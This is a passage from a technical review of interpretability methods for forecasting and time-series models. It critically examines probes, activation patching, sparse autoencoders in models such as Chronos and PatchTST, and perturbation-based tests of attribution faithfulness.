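A perfect fit can also be meaningless if the probe is too flexible. Cacioli trained a linear probe on 26 numbers using activations with 4,096 dimensions, and it reached an R-squared of 1.0 at every layer. A linear probe with so many more dimensions than examples can fit almost any 26 values. He therefore checked that the probe's direction agreed with the main direction of variation in the activations, then tested whether the direction affected the model's behaviour.

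In this test, the models had to say which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Cacioli moved the activations along the probe's direction and measured how much the answer changed. The effect was 4.1 times that of random directions at an early layer of Llama, but only 1.2 times at the layer that represented size most clearly, where the distances best fitted the logarithmic scale.

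The pattern was much weaker in Mistral, where the two ratios were 2.9 and 2.3. Even in Llama, the changes were at most about three percentage points. Cacioli also notes that the later layers may use size in a way that moving the activations along a single line cannot reveal.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) give a more convincing example of a quantity that a model uses. They showed language models random sequences of zeros and ones, like flips of a biased coin. Forecasting such a sequence well requires knowing its length and how many ones it contains. Linear probes read these two numbers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with an R-squared of 0.9998. The probes read the proportion of ones less accurately (0.904 and 0.779), although the proportion is closer to what the forecast requires.

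Chlon and colleagues then patched a small set of directions in Qwen between sequences with different counts. At layer 24, this restored 88% of the difference between the logits of the two possible next symbols, while patching random directions of the same size restored none of it. Replacing all the activations at that position restored 89%, so the selected directions accounted for nearly all of the effect. The researchers excluded 27 of the 256 pairs because the two original runs differed too little for the restored percentage to be reliable. This simple task now has both a probe and a causal test, though the test still relies on comparing two answers.

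Some easier checks can expose a bad probe before researchers patch the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains the same kind of probe on random numbers, on the words of the prompt alone and on the model before training. If a probe does as well on any of these as on the trained model, its success is weak evidence about what the model learned. These checks matter most for more flexible probes, because they can learn a calculation that the model itself does not perform, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns.

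### Reading a whole forecast from hidden states

A language model can forecast a series by continuing a list of numbers, but it writes the answer one token at a time. Measuring its uncertainty normally requires generating many answers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) asked whether a probe could find the distribution of these answers before the model writes the first digit.

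The experiments used Llama-2-7B, which treats every digit as a separate token. The model generated 100 answers for each series, and a probe was trained to predict the average, the median or the model's single most likely answer from the activations of the last eight layers.

The values ranged from fractions to thousands, so a probe trained with ordinary regression would learn almost nothing about small numbers. A 10% error on 5,000 adds 250,000 to the squared error, whereas a 10% error on 0.5 adds 0.0025. Piskorz and colleagues therefore split the probe into two parts. One is an ordinary classifier that predicts the order of magnitude, such as tens or hundreds, and the other predicts the value within it. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time.

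For series with values between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the model's average answer with a mean squared error of 0.006. Using the average of the past values as the prediction instead gave an error of 0.035, and using the latest value gave 0.087.

To capture uncertainty, they trained a second probe to predict seven quantiles *q* of the model's answers *y*. For a quantile at level τ, the loss is

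max( τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y) )

At the 95% level, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction that is 1 too low and only 0.05 for one that is 1 too high. The average loss is therefore lowest for a prediction that 95% of the answers fall below. The resulting 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's answers. This shows that the probe matched the model's own uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the model was right about the real series.

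The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained it on real series and tested it on datasets it had not seen, its 90% intervals contained 82% of the answers. When they trained it only on artificial series, the intervals contained 68% of the answers on real data.

Piskorz and colleagues conclude that much of the model's numerical reasoning takes place before it writes anything. Their results are consistent with this, but the probe may instead have learned to make a similar forecast of its own, since it is a neural network and the activations also contain information about the past values. A patching experiment could help decide between these explanations. If the probe has found the uncertainty that the model uses, changing the activations along the relevant directions should make the model's answers more or less spread out.

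### Yes-or-no questions about a number

Turning the forecast into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the next value will exceed 6, makes it easier to study because researchers can apply all the standard methods using the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". Chlon and colleagues tried this, and their audit suggests that the answer may not reflect the model's numerical forecast.

Qwen2.5-7B received a list of paired digits in which the second digit depended linearly on the first, with added noise. The list ended with a new first digit. Bayesian regression gives the exact probability that each digit from 0 to 9 should come next. When the model simply continued the list, its forecasts came close to these probabilities. The correlation between the model's expected digit and the one from Bayesian regression was 0.935 after 25 pairs and 0.988 after 100.

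They also asked the model whether the next value would exceed a threshold and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". The logits did not match the exact probabilities of exceeding it. The patching worked, since copying the final layer's activations from one prompt to another reproduced the first prompt's answers. Chlon and colleagues blame the form of the question, which they call an interface mismatch.

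A patching study based on "Yes" and "No" could therefore find an effect close to 1 and still explain the wrong behaviour. It would show what determines the model's answer to a question about the number, which may differ from what determines the number the model writes. However, the audit is only a brief check within a larger study, and its two prompts differed in more than the form of the answer. One was a list without instructions and the other asked a question in words, so the wording may have contributed to the mismatch.

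One can find the probability a model assigns to numbers above a threshold without asking it directly. If the model gives the digits 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 20%, 15% and 5% when it continues the list, the total for numbers above 6 is 40%. Hanna and colleagues summed the probabilities of years in the same way, and the log-odds of the total can serve as M in the patching formula. For numbers with several digits, one can generate many continuations and count how many exceed the threshold, which takes longer but measures the model's actual forecast.

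## Sparse autoencoders in forecasting models

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models, whose activations seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. Many forecasting models are now also transformers, so researchers can train SAEs on them in almost the same way. It is less clear what the SAEs will find, because a temperature of 20.4°C, unlike a word, means little without the readings around it. An SAE also produces a dictionary of latents from any activations, so finding latents does not show that the model uses them to forecast.

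### Turning numbers into tokens

Chronos-T5 is a transformer that forecasts time series using a language-model design. It turns each value in a series into a token by normalising it and assigning it to one of 4,096 bins, then predicts the next token much as a language model predicts the next word. Sampling several continuations gives a predicted distribution, which researchers can evaluate with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

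PatchTST instead cuts the history of each variable into patches of 16 values, with neighbouring patches overlapping by eight. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector. After the transformer layers, another linear layer turns their output into the whole forecast. Chronos-2, a later version of Chronos, also uses patches. According to *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), it alternates between attention across time and attention across related series.

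The choice of token affects what a latent can represent. A token for a patch of 16 hourly temperatures can contain a rise or a spike. Each token in Chronos-T5 represents a single binned value, so a latent for "rise" has to rely on information that attention has brought in from other time steps.

What an SAE covers also depends on where the researcher attaches it. Each transformer layer contains attention and a feed-forward network (FFN, also called an MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. An SAE on the residual stream covers everything the model has calculated up to that layer, while an SAE inside an FFN covers only that network's contribution.

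### Ablating latents in Chronos

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained SAEs at six points in Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters. Its 24 encoder blocks process the past values and its 24 decoder blocks generate the forecast. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, eight times the width of the residual stream. Instead of penalising the size of the code, Mishra kept only the 64 largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero:

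z = TopK( W(x − b) + c ), x̂ = Vz + b

To label the latents, Mishra ran the model on synthetic series with known properties, such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden shifts in level. Each latent got the label of the property its activity correlated with most strongly, or no label if every correlation was weak. Across all six SAEs, 82.8% of the latents had no label.

Mishra then tested individual latents on the ETT benchmark, a standard collection of electricity-transformer data. For each test, Mishra set one latent to zero, decoded the remaining code, put the result back into the model and measured the CRPS of the forecasts. Mishra tested 64 latents in each of three encoder blocks, then 200 latents in the final block with more data. All 392 ablations raised the CRPS. The table shows the results for the three sets of 64.

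| Encoder block | Latents with a label | Most common labels | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (early) | 4.9% | High frequency, high volatility | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| 11 (middle) | 25.8% | Upward level shift, noise | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| 23 (final) | 59.8% | Seasonality, upward level shift | 2.98 | 11.65 |

Mishra concludes that Chronos-T5 uses every latent tested and that the middle of the encoder matters most, although the final block has the widest range of labelled concepts. Since seasonal latents are rare in the middle block, Mishra also infers that the model relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising cycles.

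The labels are weak evidence for that last inference. In block 11, 1,024 latents are labeled as detecting an upward shift but fewer than ten a downward shift, and 220 are labeled as detecting a rising trend but only 16 a falling one. A forecaster needs to detect falls as much as rises, so many of these latents may just respond to high values, which are common after an upward shift.

The share of unlabelled latents may also be less of a problem than it seems, because most of those in the encoder may be unused. Only 4.8%, 23.3% and 54.0% of the latents in the three encoder blocks were active at all, which is close to the percentages that had a label. If most of the unlabelled latents are unused, the final block appears richer partly because more of its dictionary is in use.

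### What the ablations measure

Mishra subtracts the original CRPS from the CRPS after ablating a latent. But the ablated run replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which is imperfect even when no latent is removed. If "original" means the unmodified model, each result includes the effect of reconstruction error as well as the effect of removing the latent.

The reconstruction seems to account for nearly all of the rise. Across the 200 latents tested, the rise averaged 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 and a maximum of 2.44, and 200 different latents are unlikely to be almost equally important. Mishra also removed them cumulatively, and the CRPS went from 3.59 at the start to 3.58 with all 200 removed.

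Both results make sense if inserting the SAE by itself raises the CRPS by about 2.37. The CRPS would then be about 1.22 for the unmodified model and 3.59 with the reconstruction, whether one latent was missing or 200. If the baseline were instead the complete reconstruction, removing any one latent would make the forecasts much worse, yet removing all 200 would not make them worse at all. This is an inference from the published numbers, as Mishra does not report the CRPS for a complete reconstruction, which would settle the question.

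If this reading is right, the 392 positive results are weak evidence that every latent matters, because an ablation would raise the CRPS even if the latent did nothing. The same problem could explain much of the typical effect in the other blocks. It cannot explain the largest effects, since a rise of 38.61 is 30 times the median for block 11. A few latents in the middle of the encoder probably matter a lot.

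Even those results are hard to interpret. Removing 64 latents from block 11 gave a CRPS of 25.32, lower than the CRPS after removing only the most important one. Mishra ranked the latents the same way for both tests, so the group of 64 should include that latent. Perhaps some latents normally offset each other, and removing only one of them produces activations unlike any that occurred in training. Noise may also contribute, because these tests used only 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. In the final block, removing 64 latents seemed to improve the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73 in the small test, but this improvement disappeared in the larger test.

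An ablation with no effect can also mislead, because removing a component may leave the forecast unchanged if another component holds the same information. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2026) reports redundant components in the middle layers of leading forecasting foundation models, which are trained on many datasets and then applied to new series. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) reports blocks of layers with nearly the same representations.

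### A small forecaster without superposition

In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. For example, three directions can fit on a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and the model can still distinguish the three concepts if only one is active at a time. SAEs are useful for language models largely because they can separate such concepts, and a larger dictionary usually reveals more of them.

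Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for the same pattern in a single-layer PatchTST with 16 to 128 dimensions. This model forecast about as well as the published three-layer version on weather and electricity data, but worse on road traffic. Yıldırım trained SAEs on the activations inside the FFN, with dictionaries 0.5, 1 and 4 times the width of that layer. The smallest dictionary had only 16 latents.

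Yıldırım then replaced the activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the change in forecast error. If the layer held many concepts in superposition, the largest dictionary should preserve the forecast much better than the smallest. Across eight benchmarks and four forecast lengths, the average difference between the two was only 0.214%. For electricity forecasts 96 steps ahead, the smallest dictionary raised the error by 3.28% and the largest by 2.89%.

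SAEs can find seemingly interpretable latents even in untrained transformers, so Yıldırım avoids judging latents by their appearance. In one of the tests used instead, multiplying the ten most active latents by five moved the forecasts by 0.031 on average, on a scale where each variable has a standard deviation of about 1. Yıldırım considers this minimal, but it is not negligible compared with the forecast error. For weather forecasts 96 steps ahead, the shift was 0.029 and the mean absolute error was 0.199.

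These results support Yıldırım's main claim, that a transformer can forecast these benchmarks well without strong superposition. They may also explain why DLinear, the simple linear forecaster, does so well on the same data. However, the smallest dictionary never raised the error by more than 3.3%, so a larger one had little room to improve on it. For electricity forecasts 720 steps ahead, the smallest dictionary used an average of 0.6 latents per patch and still raised the error by only 2%. Such a small increase could mean that the layer needs few concepts, or that the forecast does not depend much on the layer's detailed activations.

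In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) point out that a model can compute complicated properties without superposition. They trained linear probes on PatchTST before and after each part of the first layer. Probes on the initial patch vectors already predicted whether a patch rose or fell with at least 94.9% accuracy. The variance within the patch, the roughness of its steps and the evenness of its frequencies were much harder to predict. For these properties, the probes' accuracy was 28% to 55% across four classes, where chance is 25%.

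A linear formula cannot measure variance. The patches (−1, 1) and (1, −1) have equal variance, and their average is the flat patch (0, 0). A linear formula must give the flat patch the average of the other two patches' scores, so it cannot score the flat patch low and both of the others high. The FFN is nonlinear, and it raised the probes' accuracy on the three properties by an average of 20.4 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for attention.

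The two studies are compatible. A layer with 32 dimensions can represent variance, roughness and a few other statistics without overlap. It can perform useful non-linear computation and still not need a dictionary larger than its width.

### Size, data or method

Yıldırım contrasts the PatchTST results with the structure that Mishra found in Chronos-T5. If the difference is real, model size is a plausible explanation. Superposition should arise when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Chronos-T5-Large was trained on many kinds of series, and each small PatchTST was trained on one dataset. The test data are a less likely explanation, because both studies used ETT.

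The studies measured different things. Mishra used one dictionary size and tested whether removing a latent changes the forecast. That test cannot show superposition, because removing a concept would also worsen the forecasts of a model with one concept per dimension. Yıldırım varied the dictionary size but examined only the FFN. If the reconstruction explains most of Mishra's results in the final encoder block, the studies' findings there are also closer than they first appear, since removing individual latents from Chronos-T5 and amplifying the most active ones in PatchTST both had fairly small effects on the forecast.

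Differences in method therefore probably explain much of the apparent disagreement, and differences in model size and training data may explain the rest. To test this, one could train dictionaries of several sizes on Chronos-T5 and compare each ablation with the complete reconstruction. Training the small PatchTST on many datasets would then separate the effect of model size from that of training data.

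In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) report SAE latents that match coherent temporal patterns in another large forecaster, which Yıldırım identifies as Chronos-2. However, such a match is not evidence that the forecast depends on the pattern.

*TimeSAE* goes further by changing latents in a forecaster called MOMENT. Increasing certain latents shifts the forecast in a predictable, linear way, which is better evidence of an effect on the output. However, the SAE explains only 79% of the variation in the activations, and a linear shift is less surprising near the output, where little non-linear calculation remains and even a random direction could produce one.

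Yıldırım expects superposition to be more likely in models of financial or medical series, because these depend on more kinds of pattern than the usual benchmarks do. The experiments on PatchTST do not test this.

### An autoencoder designed for series

Standard SAEs treat each token as an isolated vector, although neighbouring patches overlap and belong to particular variables. Liu and Xie designed TSAE to take this structure into account. It has one dictionary that all variables share and a smaller private dictionary for each variable:

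reconstruction = D(shared) z(shared) + D(variable) z(variable) + b

In a share model, a sudden spike can occur in both volume and volatility, so a latent for it belongs in the shared dictionary. A latent for a weekly dip that occurs only in volume belongs in the private dictionary for volume. Training encourages this division but does not guarantee it.

TSAE also separates the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its strength. An ordinary sparsity penalty shrinks every active latent. Suppose one latent should have a strength of 3. Minimising (3 − c)² + αc gives c = 3 − α/2, so with α = 1 its strength falls to 2.5. This is a problem if the strength should correspond to a physical quantity, such as a slope. TSAE uses

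z = m(h) if g(h) > 0, and 0 otherwise

where *h* is the activation vector, *g* decides whether the latent is active and *m* estimates its strength. The penalty applies to *g*, so training can reduce the number of active latents without directly shrinking their strengths.

The third change discourages latents from switching on and off between similar patches. The training loss includes

w × ‖z(next patch) − z(this patch)‖₁, with w = e^(−d²/2)

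where *d* is the distance between the two patches of raw data. Identical patches have a weight of 1, so TSAE pays the full penalty for describing them differently. At a distance of 2 the weight is only 0.14, so the code can change freely when the series changes.

Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four other SAEs on PatchTST, using three ETT datasets and a weather dataset. They measured how much the forecast changed when each SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. TSAE changed it least on all four datasets, with an error 4.3% to 26.4% lower than the best alternative's. On the dataset with the smallest advantage, the errors were 0.0051 and 0.0053, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

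The comparison favours TSAE because Liu and Xie fine-tuned it after the main training to preserve the model's forecasts, but trained the other SAEs only on their usual objectives. A fairer test would fine-tune all five. TSAE's advantage also disappeared on DLinear, where an SAE with only the separate decision and strength had a 13% lower error.

TSAE's latents switched less often than the alternatives' on all four datasets. Removing the private dictionaries raised the switching rate by 39% to 69% on the ETT data, whereas removing the penalty on switching had a smaller effect. But TSAE was not consistently better at matching latents to physical properties. On one ETT dataset, its latents' average correlation with these properties was 0.57, compared with 0.75 for another SAE.

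TSAE's codes are also long, with 205 to 251 active latents for each patch of only 16 values. The activations include information from other patches too, so the code is not simply a longer version of the input. Still, an analyst could not read 200 latents for every patch and would have to select a few.

### Six checks on a latent

Liu and Xie also propose TSEVAL, a set of six checks that keeps different claims about latents apart.

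| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the reconstruction match the original activations? |
| Coherence | Is the latent active for a consistent set of variables and times? |
| Calibration | Does its activity follow a measurable property, such as slope or volatility? |
| Forecast sensitivity | Does removing it from the reconstruction change the forecast error? |
| Hidden-space control | Does removing it from the original activations have a similar effect? |
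| Input baselines | Does it provide information that scores for the inputs do not? |

The sensitivity check avoids the problem with the Chronos-T5 ablations. It calculates

effect of latent i = error(reconstruction without i) − error(complete reconstruction)

so the reconstruction error is present on both sides of the subtraction. Using the CRPS values inferred for the final block of Chronos-T5, removing one latent would have an effect of about 3.59 − 3.59 = 0 instead of 2.37.

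The hidden-space control subtracts the same latent from the original activations. This avoids the reconstruction error because everything the SAE failed to capture stays in place. If the two checks disagree, the effect of the latent depends on what the reconstruction has already changed, which is a reason not to attribute the effect to the latent alone.

In a case study, Liu and Xie selected latents that followed a physical property of the series and compared each with a similarly active latent that followed the property less closely. Removing the selected latents from the shared dictionary changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing the comparison latents. For private latents, the ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the other two. A latent can therefore follow volatility closely and have no special importance for the forecast. The study used a single training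 run and only a few latents, so the ratios are not reliable averages.

### Concepts in patient records

Hospital records are harder to divide into patches, because staff measure different things at irregular times. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, designed an SAE for models that process 48 hours of intensive-care data. Each latent has a small set of variables and up to four time windows. A window is a bell curve over time,

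g(t) = e^(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is its centre and σ its width. One latent might combine low blood pressure with the use of drugs that raise it, and be active mainly between the tenth and twentieth hours.

A separate network then learns to select, for each patient, a set of latents from which the original model's prediction can be recovered. Yeo and colleagues tested the selection by replacing the recorded events it ranked highest and measuring the change in the prediction. On four of five models, this changed the prediction more than replacing the events chosen by attention, integrated gradients or the other methods tested. On the remaining model, the score was 0.016, compared with 0.071 for the best alternative. That model mixes information from different variables, which makes it difficult to assign a latent to a few of them.

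The time windows hardly affected these scores and mainly make the latents easier to read. Restricting each latent to a few variables mattered much more, and removing this restriction lowered the scores by 58% to 75%. When Yeo and colleagues retrained everything from scratch, matched latents shared 77% of their variables, so the dictionary is fairly stable but not unique.

A language model wrote the latents' labels, and four clinicians rated a sample of them for plausibility, giving average scores of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. Much of the method's advantage in producing readable explanations depended on these labels. Without them, its explanations were no longer clearly better than ones based on scores for individual measurements. The ratings show that the labels make medical sense, but not that the model uses the concepts they name.

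The study shows that SAEs can handle complicated series. But its prediction tasks each had two outcomes, such as death or survival, so it doesn't show that SAEs can explain a choice among many diagnoses or a predicted length of stay.

### Patching a time-series transformer

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applied activation patching to a model that identifies which of nine speakers pronounced a Japanese vowel, using 25 time steps of audio data. The model has three layers with eight attention heads each and is right 97.6% of the time.

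The clean run used a recording that the model classified correctly with near certainty. The corrupted run used another recording of the same speaker, to whom the model gave a probability of only 10.7%. Copying all the first layer's attention heads from the clean run raised this probability to 89%. Doing the same in the second and third layers gave 87% and 82%, so the first layer's advantage was small.

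Individual heads differed more. Patching the most influential head in the first layer raised the probability by 0.68. When the researchers patched that head separately at each of the 25 time steps, the increases added up to only 0.43. Kalnāre and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between time steps.

The probability scale could produce such a gap without any interaction between time steps. Raising the probability from 10.7% to 78.7% adds 3.43 to its log-odds. If each of the 25 time steps contributed equally to this increase, patching one step alone would raise the probability by about 0.014, and the 25 separate increases would sum to 0.35. The same change in log-odds has a smaller effect on probability near 10% than near 50%, so patching the steps together appears to have a larger effect than the sum of patching each separately. Measuring the contrast between the correct speaker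 and the one the model chose would avoid most of this distortion.

Other results do point to interactions. The separate effects of the eight heads in the first layer add up to 3.40, far more than the effect of patching the whole layer, so their effects must overlap. Combining the five most influential patches raised the probability to 54%, but adding the sixth lowered it to 48%, although that patch had helped on its own. These findings come from one pair of recordings, and the researchers repeated the analysis on only one other pair.

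Choosing recordings is also difficult, because two recordings of a vowel differ at every time step, whereas two prompts for a language model can differ in a single word. Copying the activations at step 16 also assumes that the speaker had reached the same part of the sound in both recordings. Kalnāre and colleagues also trained an SAE on the model and found a latent for which the examples that activated it most strongly all came from one speaker and had similar waveforms. They did not test whether changing this latent affects the classification.

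In PatchTST, Kim and Kim matched the runs more closely by shuffling the input in chunks of 16 steps, which changes only the order of the values. They then restored the clean output of either attention or the FFN in the first layer and measured how much of the forecast error this removed. Restoring the FFN removed more of the error on seven of eight datasets, but the FFN receives its input from attention, so its clean output already includes attention's clean contribution. Kim and Kim therefore draw conclusions only from restoring attention, which helped least on the datasets where attention had added almost nothing to the probes' accuracy.

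The relative contributions of attention and the FFN also depend on how the model divides the series into tokens. In iTransformer, where one token holds the entire history of a variable, attention improved the probes about 2.5 times as much as the FFN did. When Kim and Kim reduced PatchTST's patches to single values, the FFN's average contribution to the probes fell from 20.4 percentage points to 2.3. Its contribution returned with patches of two values. A finding about one forecaster's FFN may therefore not apply to another forecaster that divides the series differently.

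Removing a component from a trained model can also make the component seem more necessary for the task than it is. When Kim and Kim removed attention from trained PatchTST models, the average forecast error rose by 14.4%. When they trained the models without attention from the start, the error was only 2.0% higher than with attention.

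## Testing whether an explanation is right

Researchers test explanations indirectly because they cannot look up the correct attributions for a trained network. Checking that the scores add up is not enough because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, methods that guarantee conservation pass trivially. Most tests of faithfulness instead alter the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and measure how the output changes. Researchers designed these perturbation tests for class probabilities, and some of the tests' assumptions fail for other outputs.

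### The standard perturbation test

The tester replaces the highest-ranked inputs one after another with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the ranking is right, the probability should fall quickly. The tester then starts again with the lowest-ranked inputs, which should make little difference. The degradation score (DS) is the average gap between the two curves:

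DS = (1/m) Σᵢ ( pᵢ with least relevant first − pᵢ with most relevant first )

where pᵢ is the probability after *i* replacements and *m* is the number of steps. Suppose the share model gives up a probability of 53%. Replacing the two highest-ranked inputs lowers it to 40% and then 30%, while replacing the two lowest-ranked lowers it to 52% and then 50%. The score is (0.12 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.16. A random ranking would score about zero on average.

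Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even for a simple classifier. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the inputs an explanation selects, so a large fall is good. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting all the other inputs, so a small fall is good. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change the attributions predict and the actual change.

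Suppose the predicted probability of "up" starts at 50%. Heavy volume or a rise yesterday adds 30 points, with no further gain from having both, and low volatility adds 10. With all three present, the probability is 90%. An explanation that selects only volume does better on sufficiency, because volume alone gives 80% and low volatility alone gives 60%. But an explanation that selects only volatility does better on comprehensiveness, because deleting low volatility lowers the probability by 10 points and deleting volume changes nothing. Neither explanation is false, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of test.

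### Assumptions that fail for other outputs

The standard test assumes that removing evidence lowers the output. In the formula for the share's return, setting yesterday's return to zero lowers the forecast from +0.40% to −0.05%, but lowering volatility to its baseline value raises it to +0.50%. Both changes are in the direction implied by the attributions, which are 0.375 for yesterday's return and −0.10 for volatility. A test that accepts only decreases would count the second change as a failure. Shanklin and colleagues limit their analysis to scores for which higher means stronger support, and note that signed tests for other regression models must first specify which changes support the explanation.

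With several classes, the test must also measure the quantity that the attributions explain. In the earlier three-class example, heavy volume raises the logit of "up" but lowers its probability, so a correct explanation of the logit would fail a test based on the probability.

The replacement value can also distort the test. A return of zero is typical of a flat day, and if the share model has learned this, replacing past returns with zeros will raise the probability of flat. Correct attributions for up would then score well, while equally correct attributions for flat would score badly. Replacing single values in a series can create an unrealistic history too, like the artificial temperature jumps described earlier.

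Finally, probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to average results over many cases, whereas prices and returns have no common scale.

### Test results that depend on the class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, looked for differences between classes in four time series datasets. Three had two classes, and the fourth, on electrical devices, had seven. They trained two kinds of network, explained the predictions with five attribution methods and tested the explanations by replacing input values in several ways, including with constants from −2 to 2.

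Integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and occlusion, which removes parts of the input, usually had the highest average scores. But these averages often reflected high scores for only one class. On the FordB dataset, for example, scores for class 1 varied widely and were often high, while those for class 0 clustered around zero with every kind of replacement. Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate some replacement values with a particular class. In support of this, positive constants often worked much better as replacements than negative ones.

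To make such differences visible, they subtract a penalty from the average score:

adjusted score = average DS − α × ½ × (average difference between pairs of classes)

With two equally common classes and α = 1, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores. On the FordA dataset, occlusion scored 0.205 on average with one network when zeros replaced the inputs, but its adjusted score was −0.001, so one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero.

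The penalty is weaker with more classes. Suppose an attribution method scores 0.3 on six classes and zero on the seventh. The average is 0.257. Only six of the 21 pairs of classes have different scores, so the penalty is 0.043 and the adjusted score is still 0.214, even though the method failed on one class. Baer and colleagues warn that averaging over pairs may understate the problem on their seven-class dataset. Reporting the lowest class score next to the average would make such a failure visible.

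### Comparing the test with a known answer

When an attribution method scores better on one class than another, the test may be at fault, or the method may really work better on that class. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) investigated this with eight artificial datasets. Each series had 150 steps of noise and one added pattern, such as a pulse or a wave. The pattern was either twice as tall or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. Because they had placed the pattern, they could measure how well the highest attributions located it.

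By this measure, the attributions were better for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, but by the perturbation test they were better for class 0 on six. In one case, occlusion scored 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1 on locating a wave, but 0.56 and 0.23 on the perturbation test. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

Baer and colleagues conclude that a model's sensitivity to an input is not a reliable sign that the attributions have found the right pattern. However, the answer key may also be partly wrong. When the classes differ only in the length of the pattern, a network could recognise the short pattern by the noise that follows it, which the answer key marks as irrelevant. Baer and colleagues also say that a network may use only part of a pattern, such as the edge of a level shift. The answer key is therefore not necessarily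 a better guide to what the model uses than the perturbation test.

### Dropping the sign for regression

*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) is a software library that compares attribution methods on about 50 tabular datasets. To adapt several perturbation tests to regression, it ranks the inputs by the absolute size of their attributions and measures the absolute change in the output. It also scales the quantity being predicted to a range from 0 to 1, so that large numbers do not dominate the results.

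The researchers found that keeping the signs of the attributions gave less satisfactory results than using absolute values. In one test on diamond prices, when they removed inputs in order of signed attribution, the sufficiency score changed a lot at first, hardly at all in the middle, and a lot again at the end. With absolute values, the largest changes came first, as they expected. A signed ranking puts inputs with strong positive effects at one end and those with strong negative effects at the other. A correct explanation should therefore produce large changes at both ends, so the first curve isn't evidence against the attributions.

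Absolute values solve the problem of rewarding only falls, but they also hide errors of direction. In the share formula, an explanation that gave volatility +0.10 instead of −0.10 would receive the same score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) shows that attributions can predict the size of an effect better than its direction. It compares attributions for 116 sparse autoencoder latents with the effects of changing those latents. For a linear model, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and −0.05 for its direction, which was not significantly different from zero. The weights of a linear probe predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

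To keep the sign without assuming that the output should fall, the tester can compare the predicted change with the actual change for each input or group of inputs, as infidelity does. Even correct Shapley values can have some infidelity because they can differ from the effect of any single change.

Sithakoul and colleagues repeat their tests with random attributions as a control. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) does the same for groups of models that fit the data about equally well. On Californian house prices, its rank correlation measure of SHAP's faithfulness averaged 0.62, compared with about zero for random attributions. On wine ratings, the correlations were about 0.3, which is above chance but still weak.

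BEExAI's rankings can make the differences between methods look larger than they are. Sampled Shapley values came first on at least 59% of datasets in four of the tests on neural networks. But on the diamond data, with a model made of decision trees, three methods had comprehensiveness scores of 0.199, 0.197 and 0.195, which differ by less than their standard deviations of about 0.01. The benchmark also leaves out ten regression datasets on which the models explained less than 30% of the variance, so its results may not apply to quantities that are very hard to predict.

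### FEXVAL and household electricity

Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026), in *Validating Explainer Methods*, propose a set of tests for numerical forecasts called FEXVAL. After checking how well the forecasting model fits, they measure three properties of the explanations:

- Consistency: the researchers divide the data into groups with similar distributions of the predicted quantity. An input passes if the spread of its attributions does not differ significantly between groups.
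- Stability: they cluster similar cases and measure how often the same input is the most important one in different clusters.
- Faithfulness: they replace the input with the highest positive attribution by its average, which should lower the forecast. They then do the same for the input with the most negative attribution, which should raise it.

FEXVAL was tested on models that predict the yearly electricity use per square metre of 1,262 Irish households from 14 characteristics, such as floor area and the number of adults. SHAP and LIME were used to explain a model made of decision trees. The other two methods, linear regression and the explainable boosting machine, are models that can be interpreted directly. The explainable boosting machine adds up a learned curve for each input.

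| | SHAP | LIME | Explainable boosting | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance the model explains | 67% | 67% | 61% | 54% |
| Consistency | 100% | 86% | 93% | 14% |
| Average stability | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Change after replacing top positive input | −7.3 | −6.9 | −7.9 | −5.3 |
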